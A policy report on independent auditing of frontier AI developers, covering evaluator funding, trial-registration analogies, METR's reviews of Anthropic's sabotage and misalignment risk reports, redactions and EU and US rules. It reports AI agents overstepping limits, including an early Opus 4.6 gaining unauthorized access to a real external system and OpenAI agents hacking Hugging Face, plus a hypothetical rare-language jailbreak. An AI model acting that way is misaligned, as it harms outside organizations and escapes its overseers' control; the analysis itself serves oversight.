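The closest existing equivalent is the *AI Safety Fund* of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The fund's money came from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies. It has made two rounds of grants for independent research, including work on evaluations, but it does not assign assessors to particular models. An outside institute ran the fund until the Forum took over, after the institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing. In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposed a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators.

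The arrangement AI companies have agreed to so far looks more like the old system in Gujarat, because they will hire their own auditors. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, leading AI companies have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, 2026. In November Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, had already pointed to a "giant loophole" in the White House agreement and asked who would audit the auditors. Desai's company sells accredited AI assessments, so it would gain from stricter rules about who may audit, but the question is reasonable, and Gujarat addressed it with back-checks.

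The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says evaluators shouldn't accept payment that depends on their findings or do other significant business with the companies they assess. These conditions would rule out the most blatant conflicts of interest, but a company could still choose its evaluator, who might want to be hired again.

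Removing company money wouldn't make evaluators neutral either. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, points out that many of the Forum's twelve member organizations grew with money from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much of the work on AI risk, and that people move between these organizations, their funders and AI companies. A donor worried about AI might prefer alarming findings, as a developer might prefer reassuring ones. A common fund would need several kinds of donors, and rules that stop any of them from choosing the assessors.

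### Where the pollution comparison fails

Back-checks in Gujarat worked because the pollution could be measured again. Two competent people who sampled the same chimney ten days apart should get similar readings, so a large and consistent gap suggested that the auditor had cheated or been careless. Some AI tests can be checked in the same way, such as the public multiple-choice tests that Epoch AI repeated.

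Tests of dangerous abilities are harder to check. If one team finds that a model solves 20% of a set of hacking problems and another gets 45% from the same model, the first team may have been honest but worse at prompting. However, it is much easier to miss an ability than to fake one, provided the second team keeps records of the model's successful attempts. A fund could therefore have a second team try to beat a random sample of assessors' scores, and cut the pay of assessors whose scores were often far too low. This would reward effort without requiring proof of dishonesty.

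Random assignment would also be harder for AI. The Gujarat experiment could draw on more than 30 certified audit firms that did much the same work, whereas AI evaluators are fewer and more specialized. A group that studies deception can't easily take over a test of virology knowledge. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where they need time to learn about a client. A fund could assign AI evaluators at random within each specialty, although some specialties might have only two or three.

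The plants also knew when the auditors were coming, so they could run their cleaning equipment that day. An AI company could similarly give an evaluator a better-behaved version of its model than the one it releases. Evaluators could reduce this risk by repeating some tests on the released version.

### Antidepressant trials that changed on the way to print

An honest tester doesn't help the public if the results stay hidden. In the US, a drug company must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial it intends to use in seeking approval for a drug. The company must set the methods in advance and later report the results, good or bad, to the agency. Doctors, however, mostly learn about drugs from journals.

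*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the two records for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients.

| FDA's judgment | Trials | Published as the FDA saw them | Published as positive despite the FDA's judgment | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

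Of the 51 published trials, 48 (94%) appeared positive, while the FDA judged 51% of the 74 trials positive. The published articles also made the drugs look about a third more effective than the full record did, with an average advantage over placebo of 0.41 standard deviations rather than 0.31.

In each of the 11 recast trials, the drug had failed on the main outcome the company had named in advance. The published articles presented a different, favorable result as if it had been the main one. Nine omitted the original outcome and two gave it less prominence.

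These figures don't show whether companies didn't submit the bad results or journals refused them. The count of unpublished trials also needs a qualification. *Hiding negative trials by pooling them* looked at 74 antidepressant trials in the FDA's records and found that only nine were missing from print altogether. Another 23 appeared only in articles that combined several trials, and for about four-fifths of those, readers couldn't find the individual trial's result on the original question. The weld company did much the same when it averaged the results from its two factories.

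The FDA's advance record of trials protected the agency's decisions, because its staff could see the failed trials. It helped doctors much less, since few would look up FDA reviews. An AI developer that registered its tests only with a regulator could mislead its customers in the same way.

### Heart trials before and after public registration

The US government opened a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000. Leading medical journals announced in 2004 that they would publish only trials registered in advance, and a 2007 law made registration mandatory for many trials.

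Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked at 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, funded by one US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 on. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

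Registration could have this effect because a trial usually measures many outcomes. Suppose a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing beneficial on any one outcome. If researchers can choose the best outcome afterward, their chance of having a benefit to report is 22% with ten unrelated outcomes and 40% with 20. Kaplan and Irvin found that 12 of the 25 later trials reported a significant benefit on some heart-related outcome other than the main one. If the researchers running those trials had been free to switch their main outcome, about half of the trials might have looked successful, close to the share before 2000.

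But Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge that the comparison can't prove registration caused the fall. Every registered trial was also a later one, and other things changed over the same years. Patients' ordinary care improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help. The institute became more involved in running trials, and reporting standards became stricter.

The later trials also more often counted deaths, heart attacks and other illness, and less often measured things like blood pressure, which are easier to improve. That doesn't seem to explain the fall, because on a rough count of the trials Kaplan and Irvin list, 7 of the 14 earlier trials that measured illness or death found a benefit, compared with 1 of the 21 later ones.

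### What registration didn't fix

*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up study, found some improvement in 30 trials of four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials and 7 of the 15 negative ones (47%, compared with 11% for the older drugs). Most negative results were still missing or misleading, because six trials were unpublished and a single favorable article combined two others.

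The paper lists no public registry number for any of the six unpublished trials. All 22 trials with a registry number were published in some form. This fits the idea that companies find it harder to withhold the results of a registered trial, but the unregistered trials may have been older, from a time when companies published less.

Enforcement has been poor. Turner and colleagues report that many journals still publish trials that researchers registered late or never registered, and that the US government had failed to collect more than $5 billion in potential fines under the 2007 law. Researchers who register a trial after seeing the data can name whichever result came out best as the trial's main outcome.

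Registration also can't stop researchers from describing a bad result as a good one. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases* covers 105 antidepressant trials and identifies five articles in which researchers reported an unfavorable main result but still concluded in the summary that the drug worked. Some journals now offer a stronger remedy, Registered Reports, in which editors review the plan and provisionally accept the article before anyone has results. More than 300 journals offered this by late 2021, but few major medical journals did.

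### Registering an AI test

An AI developer could register a plan to give a particular version of its model 200 laboratory problems, with 20 attempts at each, and to reconsider whether the model needs extra safeguards if the score is above 40%. After the test, outsiders could check whether the developer published the score and applied its own standard.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applied the STREAM checklist to three reports. The checklist already covers whether developers registered in advance what evidence would overturn their conclusions, but none of the three reports stated such evidence concretely. Leading developers also do not appear to routinely use any public registry for their safety tests, though some researchers register their own studies of AI.

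The main difficulty is that a developer can run an AI test privately before registering it. The newer antidepressant trials had a median of about 440 patients, so a company could hardly run one in secret. A company that got a lucky result would also need new patients to repeat the trial. The weld company, however, could try five batches of 20 photographs, pick one where its model scored 85%, and then register a test on that batch. The model would get the same photographs right again. To prevent this, an outsider would have to choose the photographs after the company registered the test.

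Models also change much faster than drugs. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that developers may update a model during a study, and that choices about prompts and model settings give researchers many hidden ways to affect a result. It recommends keeping the same model version throughout the study. For a company that releases a new model every month or two, it would be more practical to register a test once and promise to run it on every release, so that a missing score would be obvious.

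Drug researchers can publish their full plan without spoiling the trial, but AI test questions that become public can end up in a later model's training data. Developers could instead publish a digital fingerprint of the question file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. An auditor who later saw the questions could use the code to confirm that they were the registered ones. STREAM asks for only one sample question, which would give readers some idea of a test without revealing most of it.

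Registration suits stress tests less well when they look for failures nobody has thought of, because the developer can't name the outcome in advance. The developer could still register that a team will spend two weeks trying to make a coding agent misbehave, and commit to publishing a summary of whatever the team finds.

Drug companies put up with registration partly because they can't sell a new drug without trials. An AI developer can often release a model without running a particular test, so a strict registry may lead it to skip the test unless someone requires it.

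## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes risk reports arguing that its models are unlikely to help cause a catastrophe. Since October 2025, it has let METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an outside nonprofit in Berkeley, California, examine some of those arguments and publish criticism of them. METR has also done pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

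Anthropic can leave a bad result out of the public version of its own report or cut it from METR's review. METR has usually seen more than the public version, so it can sometimes warn readers about omissions from Anthropic's report. METR's agreement with Anthropic determines whether it can also warn them about cuts to METR's review.

| Date | Subject | What METR saw | Conditions on METR's text | What Anthropic cut |
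|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 28, 2025 | Pilot report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Full and redacted drafts, internal material, written answers, staff interviews | Several revisions during exchanges with Anthropic | Passages of its own report |
| Mar 12, 2026 | Sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 | Full report, draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Separate reviews of two drafts | Five passages of its own report |
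| May 8, 2026 | Automated research, in the February Risk Report | The report and some non-public material | Original and updated reviews | No marked passages, but some evidence stayed private |
| Oct 20, 2026 | Misalignment, in the August Risk Report | Anthropic's internal version of the report, and nothing else | Anthropic could block the review or cut any part of it | Nothing from METR's review |
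| Nov 5, 2026 | Automated research, in the August Risk Report | Private version of the report and extensive internal data | Anthropic could cut non-public information, and METR could say so | METR described every cut that mattered to its conclusions |
| Nov 5, 2026 | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Benchmark scores, training metrics, staffing and usage data, about 15 interviews | Same as above | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

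### The pilot and the Opus 4.6 report

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed whether the models Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025 might contribute substantially to a catastrophe by taking harmful actions that nobody had asked for. It rated the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic described the exercise as practice for duties it might later take on under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous AI abilities.

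METR agreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's risk report. It had more access than in any earlier evaluation and could compare the redacted draft with the full one (METR, 2025). When it found gaps in the argument, it asked for more evidence. According to METR (2025), both the report and the review went through several revisions as a result.

Revisions like these presumably improve a report, but they can also hide how weak the first draft was. METR (2026) addressed this in its next review by first reviewing the version of the Opus 4.6 report that it received on February 11, then a revised version from March 3. It published both reviews with an appendix on the differences, so readers can see from the first review what Anthropic was prepared to argue before METR objected.

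The public version of the Opus 4.6 report left out five passages, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR had read all five and could give its own view of them (METR, 2026). It also saw a draft review by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, whose job is to look for weaknesses in the company's safety work (METR, 2026).

Even so, METR could learn only what Anthropic knew. In January 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorized access to another organization's real computer system. The model had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error made this untrue. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company didn't find the incident until August, so METR couldn't have learned of it from Anthropic's records while reviewing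 the sabotage report on the same model.

The way Anthropic found the fourth incident is a good argument for outside review, because METR's involvement helped reveal it before METR had read the transcript. Anthropic had already searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three similar incidents in July. That search missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth incident, and staff noticed the omission only while gathering material to share with METR. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

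### An argument METR called inadequate

The February 2026 Risk Report also covered the danger of a model automating research and development. Anthropic argued that there was very low risk of Opus 4.6, or any of its less capable models, causing a catastrophe by doing this in any field. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but called Anthropic's evidence "inadequate to establish this".

Part of that evidence was a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR criticized its sample size, framing and coarse answer options, and cited its own earlier research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. A small sample can miss a minority view. If 14% of the staff at a hypothetical company would say a model could do their job, a survey of 20 randomly chosen employees would still find nobody who said so about one time in 20.

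METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no", which was presumably the reassuring answer. The mistake affected only one answer and may well have been innocent. But as with the JPMorgan spreadsheet error, a developer has little reason to recheck a result that makes its model look safer.

METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because its own tests suggested that the model couldn't do research and development in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of those fields. The most useful part of the review was its finding that Anthropic had reached a probably correct answer by a poor argument, and someone who heard only that METR agreed would have missed this. The same argument could give the wrong answer for a stronger model.

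Anthropic planned to revise the report in response, and METR again published two reviews. METR advised people to read the review of the original version. Without that review, there could have been no record of the miscounted answer once Anthropic corrected it.

The report also relied partly on evidence that Anthropic hadn't published, but it had no marked redactions. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, there were therefore no specific redactions to assess, and METR didn't review whether Anthropic was right to leave the evidence out. A marked redaction tells readers that something is missing and gives a reviewer something to comment on.

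### A veto that Anthropic didn't use

Anthropic published its next Risk Report in August 2026. METR's review of the section on misalignment, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions, came out on October 20 and is the harshest of the six. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact any part of the review. Anthropic did neither, but METR made minor changes, mostly to wording, after hearing from the company. METR says it didn't change any conclusions.

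Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophic harm as low. METR's best guess was that this was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do great harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. The first reason gets weaker as models become more capable. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

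METR also noted that examples Anthropic withheld from the public version made its monitoring of its models look weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic let METR report this.

One published review is weak evidence that the veto didn't matter. Even if Anthropic would have blocked three in ten harsh reviews, this one had a 70% chance of appearing. A blocked review might leave no public trace, and an evaluator that knows it can be blocked may write more gently from the start. A veto would also have been unusually awkward at the time, because five days earlier Anthropic had announced a new arrangement with METR after publicly committing to stronger independent assessment.

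METR also called the review "relatively lightweight". It worked only from Anthropic's internal report, without the wider access in the new arrangement, so it had fewer pieces of confidential evidence that Anthropic might have wanted to cut.

### The October 2026 terms

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, said the company had started giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reported that six METR staff had moved in at Anthropic and that the company couldn't veto their conclusions.

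That is true of METR's conclusions but not of all its evidence. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic kept the right to make METR redact certain sensitive findings. In the assessments published on November 5, Anthropic could require redaction of any non-public information. In return, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had required redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information.

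Charnock and colleagues had proposed something similar, including a duty to say whether redactions affected the conclusions, but they wanted the developer's right to redact to be narrow. A right to cut anything non-public is about as broad as possible, because an embedded evaluator's main advantage is access to non-public information.

### More access, but most of the best evidence missing

The larger of the two November documents is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It examines whether AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it, a question that METR had in May accused Anthropic of missing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work ran from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR took no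 payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, the units companies use to measure how much their models are used.

METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics, and data on headcount and computing power. It also interviewed researchers who could explain the figures. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself. The assessment therefore depended on Anthropic's records and on what its staff told METR.

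Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They said a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise them. They based the estimate partly on a score that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, that score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

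METR could publish those numbers, but they were only part of its case. It wrote that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its main conclusions about risk. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but even that was difficult because describing some redactions clearly would have revealed what Anthropic wanted to protect.

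The secrecy matters more because the hidden evidence was hard to interpret. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Outside experts might weigh the evidence differently, but they can't see it. According to Brinsa, METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

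Comparing October with November by the number of redactions would be unfair to Anthropic, because METR had far more confidential material in November and there was more to cut. Even after the cuts, the public probably learned more from the November assessment than it would have from another review of a single report. For example, staff in informal polls thought the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, a figure METR treated as very loose evidence. But the November cuts removed much of the evidence for METR's conclusions, whereas readers in October could see its reasons largely intact.

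### A factor of almost two

The other November document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), shows what an evaluator can find by reading both the public and private versions of a report. Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

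METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator pointed to a speedup of 1.97. The public statement of "less than two" was accurate by that measure, as the weld company's 92% was. But METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, which seems right because the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2.03.

METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. It also thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. This warning reached the public 16 weeks after July 15, although a warning is most useful before the event. Brinsa argues that if models help build their successors, oversight would have to happen during the delay before disclosure.

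### The case for redaction

Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help malicious people and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It described the November redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In remarks that Brinsa cites from the Associated Press, he defended them, saying that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster.

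That argument is strong for this assessment because METR was studying whether AI development might be speeding up dangerously. If METR had published the methods that made Anthropic's research faster, competitors could have copied them and made the problem worse.

The same facts are also commercially valuable to Anthropic, so an outsider can't tell how much of a redaction is for safety and how much is to protect a commercial lead. The safety reason also doesn't cover everything an embedded evaluator might find. A failed safeguard or a miscounted survey would rarely help a competitor train a better model, so a developer would need a different justification to cut such a finding.

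Shortly before the new terms came out, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, made the case for publishing more. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) mainly argues that nobody yet knows how to measure the risk of losing control of AI, so an evaluator's verdict is worth much less than the evidence behind it. In her view, people should have to trust METR's honesty but not its scientific judgment.

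Cotra gives three reasons. AI companies learn about one another's safety practices mainly from public documents, because private exchanges between competitors are legally and socially difficult. Outside scientists gain much less than company employees from going faster, so they may weigh safety against speed differently. Published evidence also exposes bad evaluators. If an evaluator only has to announce that a company is safe, the company can pick a friendly one and few people will notice.

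The first of these reasons and Anthropic's mostly concern different information, even though Cotra wants competitors to learn from the evidence and Anthropic wants to stop them. Learning how Anthropic checks its models for deception would probably make a competitor safer, while learning how Anthropic speeds up its experiments would mostly make it faster. The two kinds of information won't always separate neatly, but a contract could include a broad right to redact methods of making models more capable and a very limited right to redact safety failures.

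Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable. METR's August 2026 investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, included an appendix on methods but left out the prompts and code. Still, Cotra thought a careful reader of that investigation could interpret the evidence about as well as its authors, which was not true of the November assessment.

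### The bad news Anthropic did publish

Anthropic has published results that made it look worse. In the August report, it raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", although it thought the evidence could still support the old rating. METR's criticism came two months later, so Anthropic made the change without a published review forcing it to.

The report also disclosed a long failure in Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons. In May 2025, Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers, programs that block requests for help in making such weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers didn't run on contractors' conversations from then until April 2026. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic hadn't noticed the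 gap earlier and retroactively raised its risk rating for that category.

Anthropic disclosed other embarrassing things in the report. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a critical commentary, lists among its topics training on misaligned behavior during a production run and a case in which unmonitored AI agents had access to sensitive resources. A company that only wanted to look good could easily have left these out, since outsiders could hardly have discovered them.

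These disclosures harmed Anthropic somewhat, though perhaps less than it first seems. Neither of the worsened ratings rose above "low". The classifier gap had already been repaired when Anthropic told the public about it. The Next Web considered the gap more serious than the new misalignment rating, but most news coverage led with the rating. The disclosure was one part of a 186-page document, where readers could easily miss it even if nobody was trying to hide it.

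The gap also existed in February, when Anthropic published its previous Risk Report. METR's reviews of Anthropic covered sabotage, misalignment and automated research, so checking the biological safeguards wasn't its job. Anthropic has since said it is working with SecureBio, the group that retested OpenAI's o3 on virology questions. That could help, because outside reviewers can vouch only for the parts of a report they have examined.

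Skeptics reply that Anthropic chose which bad news to publish, and readers can't see what it left out. Some evidence supports them. In the two cases where METR described a difference between the private and public versions of the August report, the private version was less reassuring. The withheld examples made the monitoring look weaker, and Anthropic came closer in the private version to admitting that research speed had doubled.

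These two cases suggest that readers of a public risk report should expect the full version to be slightly less favorable, but they are too few to establish a pattern. METR also had more reason to mention private evidence when it was worse than the public account than when it agreed with it. The public knows about both differences only because Anthropic showed METR the private report.

### Internal reviewers and bank validators

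Dario Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom governments place inside banks. But a bank supervisor comes in after the bank's own validators have done most of the checking. Anthropic's closest equivalent to those validators is its internal reviewers. Bank regulators' conditions for effective challenge are useful for judging those reviewers.

Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, the internal reviewers of the pilot report, did not write the main report, so they have some distance from its argument, as a bank's validators do from a model that others built. Anthropic published their review alongside the report, whereas banks keep their validators' reports private.

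Their incentives are less reassuring. Anthropic says outside evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Employees can't meet that standard, because the company pays them and, at most AI companies, they also own shares. Bank validators depend on their employer too, which is why the 2011 guidance covered their pay. An AI company could reward its reviewers for good, critical work and publish the terms.

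At Anthropic, final decisions about major new capabilities seem to rest with senior executives, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission. Reviewers can advise them but don't appear to have the power to stop a release. The old bank guidance was stricter, calling for a seriously deficient model to be kept out of use or under tight limits until someone fixed it. According to thezvi, the Trust could also ask for an outside review but hadn't done so.

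Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a review process before internal deployment, a sign of a stronger and earlier check. This is the right time for a review, because a model can do damage inside the company before any customer sees it. The report also includes Claude's own review of the misalignment assessment. A model might spot errors that people missed, but it would be strange to give much weight to its opinion on whether models like it are trustworthy.

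Anthropic revised or planned to revise two reports after METR's criticism, which suggests that METR has had some influence, but those were changes to documents. The equivalent of stopping a bank model would be Anthropic delaying or restricting a release because a reviewer objected. METR's reviews mostly came too late for that. The October review appeared 14 weeks after the date the August report covered, and the pilot assessed models that Anthropic had already deployed.

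Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thought that if METR had to meet the independence rules for accountants, the whole organization would probably have to step aside.

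METR's published criticism is the best answer to the charge that it is too close to Anthropic. An evaluator that mainly wanted to please Anthropic wouldn't have called the company's evidence inadequate in May and "far from adequate" in October. But Gyges is right that METR lacks authority. The new terms removed Anthropic's veto over METR's conclusions but gave METR no power over Anthropic's models. A bank examiner, by contrast, can require changes, and the bank can't ask the examiner to leave.

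Whether METR had enough staff depends partly on what one expects it to do. Two and a half people were enough to produce a useful study of one question in eleven weeks, but not to monitor a whole company continuously. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said in remarks that EconoTimes took from TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. METR has the expertise, but no outsider could repeat an assessment that rests on confidential records and interviews.

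### What other companies have accepted

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot study reported in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined whether AI agents working inside those companies might deliberately cause harm. METR tested internal models and had access to their written reasoning. It didn't have that access in its later study of research speed at Anthropic.

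According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, which reposts METR's own summary, METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR used in the public report. METR stated in the public report that, except where it said otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing else important to its conclusions.

The difference from the November assessment is large. In the spring, four competing companies approved enough evidence that METR reported few important gaps, while in the autumn one company cut most of the best evidence. The subject of each study probably explains much of the contrast. Evidence about whether agents might misbehave is embarrassing but gives competitors little help, whereas they would very much want evidence about how fast a company is improving its models. If so, terms that worked well for one study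 may work badly for the next, even with the same evaluator and company.

A joint report is also less likely to make a company look bad for being open. When only one company lets an evaluator in, a critical review makes it look worse than its competitors. If four companies take part, each can see that the others face the same questions, and a company that refuses to release a certain kind of evidence stands out when the other three have agreed. The private reports weaken this effect, because each company learns its own results in full while the public sees only what the company approves.

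METR has the right to disclose Anthropic's redactions. An evaluator in OpenAI's embedded pilot secured a comparable right to explain the limits of its work. METR used its right in the opening lines of both November documents. Without that right, readers of the acceleration assessment might have thought the published benchmarks were METR's whole case.

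## Government rules and government testers

METR needed Anthropic's agreement to examine it, but a government can require a developer to run tests, let outsiders run them, report the results to a regulator or publish them. A developer with only one of these duties can still keep a bad result from being found or disclosed.

Three laws matter most for the most capable models: the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

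| | EU AI Act and its code of practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run a test | Yes, including adversarial tests | Only what the company's own published framework promises | Much as in California |
| Let outsiders test | The European Commission can test a model; companies that sign the code also use outside evaluators, with exceptions | No, but the company must disclose how far it used them | No |
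| Tell a regulator | Evaluation results and serious incidents | Summaries of risks from internal use; safety incidents | Safety incidents, within 72 hours |
| Tell the public | Signatories publish a summary where necessary | Framework, and summarized results with each new model | Much as in California |
| Starting date | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

### Europe's duty to test

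Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them by state-of-the-art methods, and to conduct and document adversarial testing. Neither American law has an equivalent requirement. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Commission can demand the documentation, including evaluation results, and can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

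The Act leaves open which tests to run and how hard to try. Much of that detail is in the safety and security chapter of a code of practice that the Commission received in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in another way that it complies with the Act. Signatories promise to test as hard as a realistic attacker would and to report the results to the Commission's AI Office. They also promise to have the model tested by qualified independent evaluators, not only by their own staff.

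A signatory can skip the outside evaluators in two situations. The first is when it can't find anyone qualified despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second is when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. The developer decides this partly by checking that the new model scores no higher for danger than the old one on some quick tests. This is a weak point, because a developer that runs those tests badly gets a low danger score and can then skip the outside evaluators who might have found a higher one.

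After release, signatories must give some independent evaluators free access, and must not retaliate against those who follow basic rules and publish what they find. A company can generally ask evaluators to delay publication by no more than 30 business days. As written, these terms are better than those most evaluators have negotiated for themselves.

### California and New York

SB 53's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. These developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of those assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. Under the law, a catastrophe is a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

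A California company therefore largely chooses its own tests. It has an obvious reason to promise little, although a framework with very few commitments would look bad next to its competitors'.

The company can redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but it must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the unredacted version for five years. METR had to negotiate for a similar right to disclose Anthropic's redactions.

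New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law, which it did in early 2026. New York allows 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, and assigns oversight to a new office in its financial regulator.

### What a developer may still keep back

None of these rules would require the weld company to disclose its 71% figure, because a missed crack is not a systemic or catastrophic risk. Article 13 of the AI Act would come closer to covering this case. It requires the seller of a "high-risk" system, a class that includes many medical devices, to tell the businesses that use it how accurate it is and what known or foreseeable circumstances could change that. This information would help a hospital buying a sepsis model, though the public would not necessarily see it. In November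 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, which were due to start in 2026 and 2027.

Suppose a developer finds that its model refuses to help with a biological weapon when asked in English, but helps when asked in a language that was rare in its training data. In Europe, a signatory would have to include this result in its report to the AI Office, but it could, and probably should, leave the details out of the public summary.

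In California, the developer would have to summarize the result if the test was part of an assessment under its framework, though one vague sentence might be enough. If the company had never promised to test rare languages and someone tried one out of curiosity, the company could argue that the result fell outside the framework. But the law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the company could hardly keep saying publicly that its safeguards worked. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the main duties cover. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

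European rules make it hard for a company to hide a dangerous result from the regulator, but fairly easy to keep it from the public. California's rules give the public a summary, but leave the company a lot of discretion over what goes into it.

### Staff who report a hidden result

Regulators will often learn of a withheld result only if an employee tells them. The EU's whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of certain EU laws, and it has covered the AI Act since August 2026. The AI Office also runs an anonymous reporting channel. But withholding a result is often legal, in which case there is no breach to report. The directive may also do little to help someone employed in San Francisco, where much of this testing happens.

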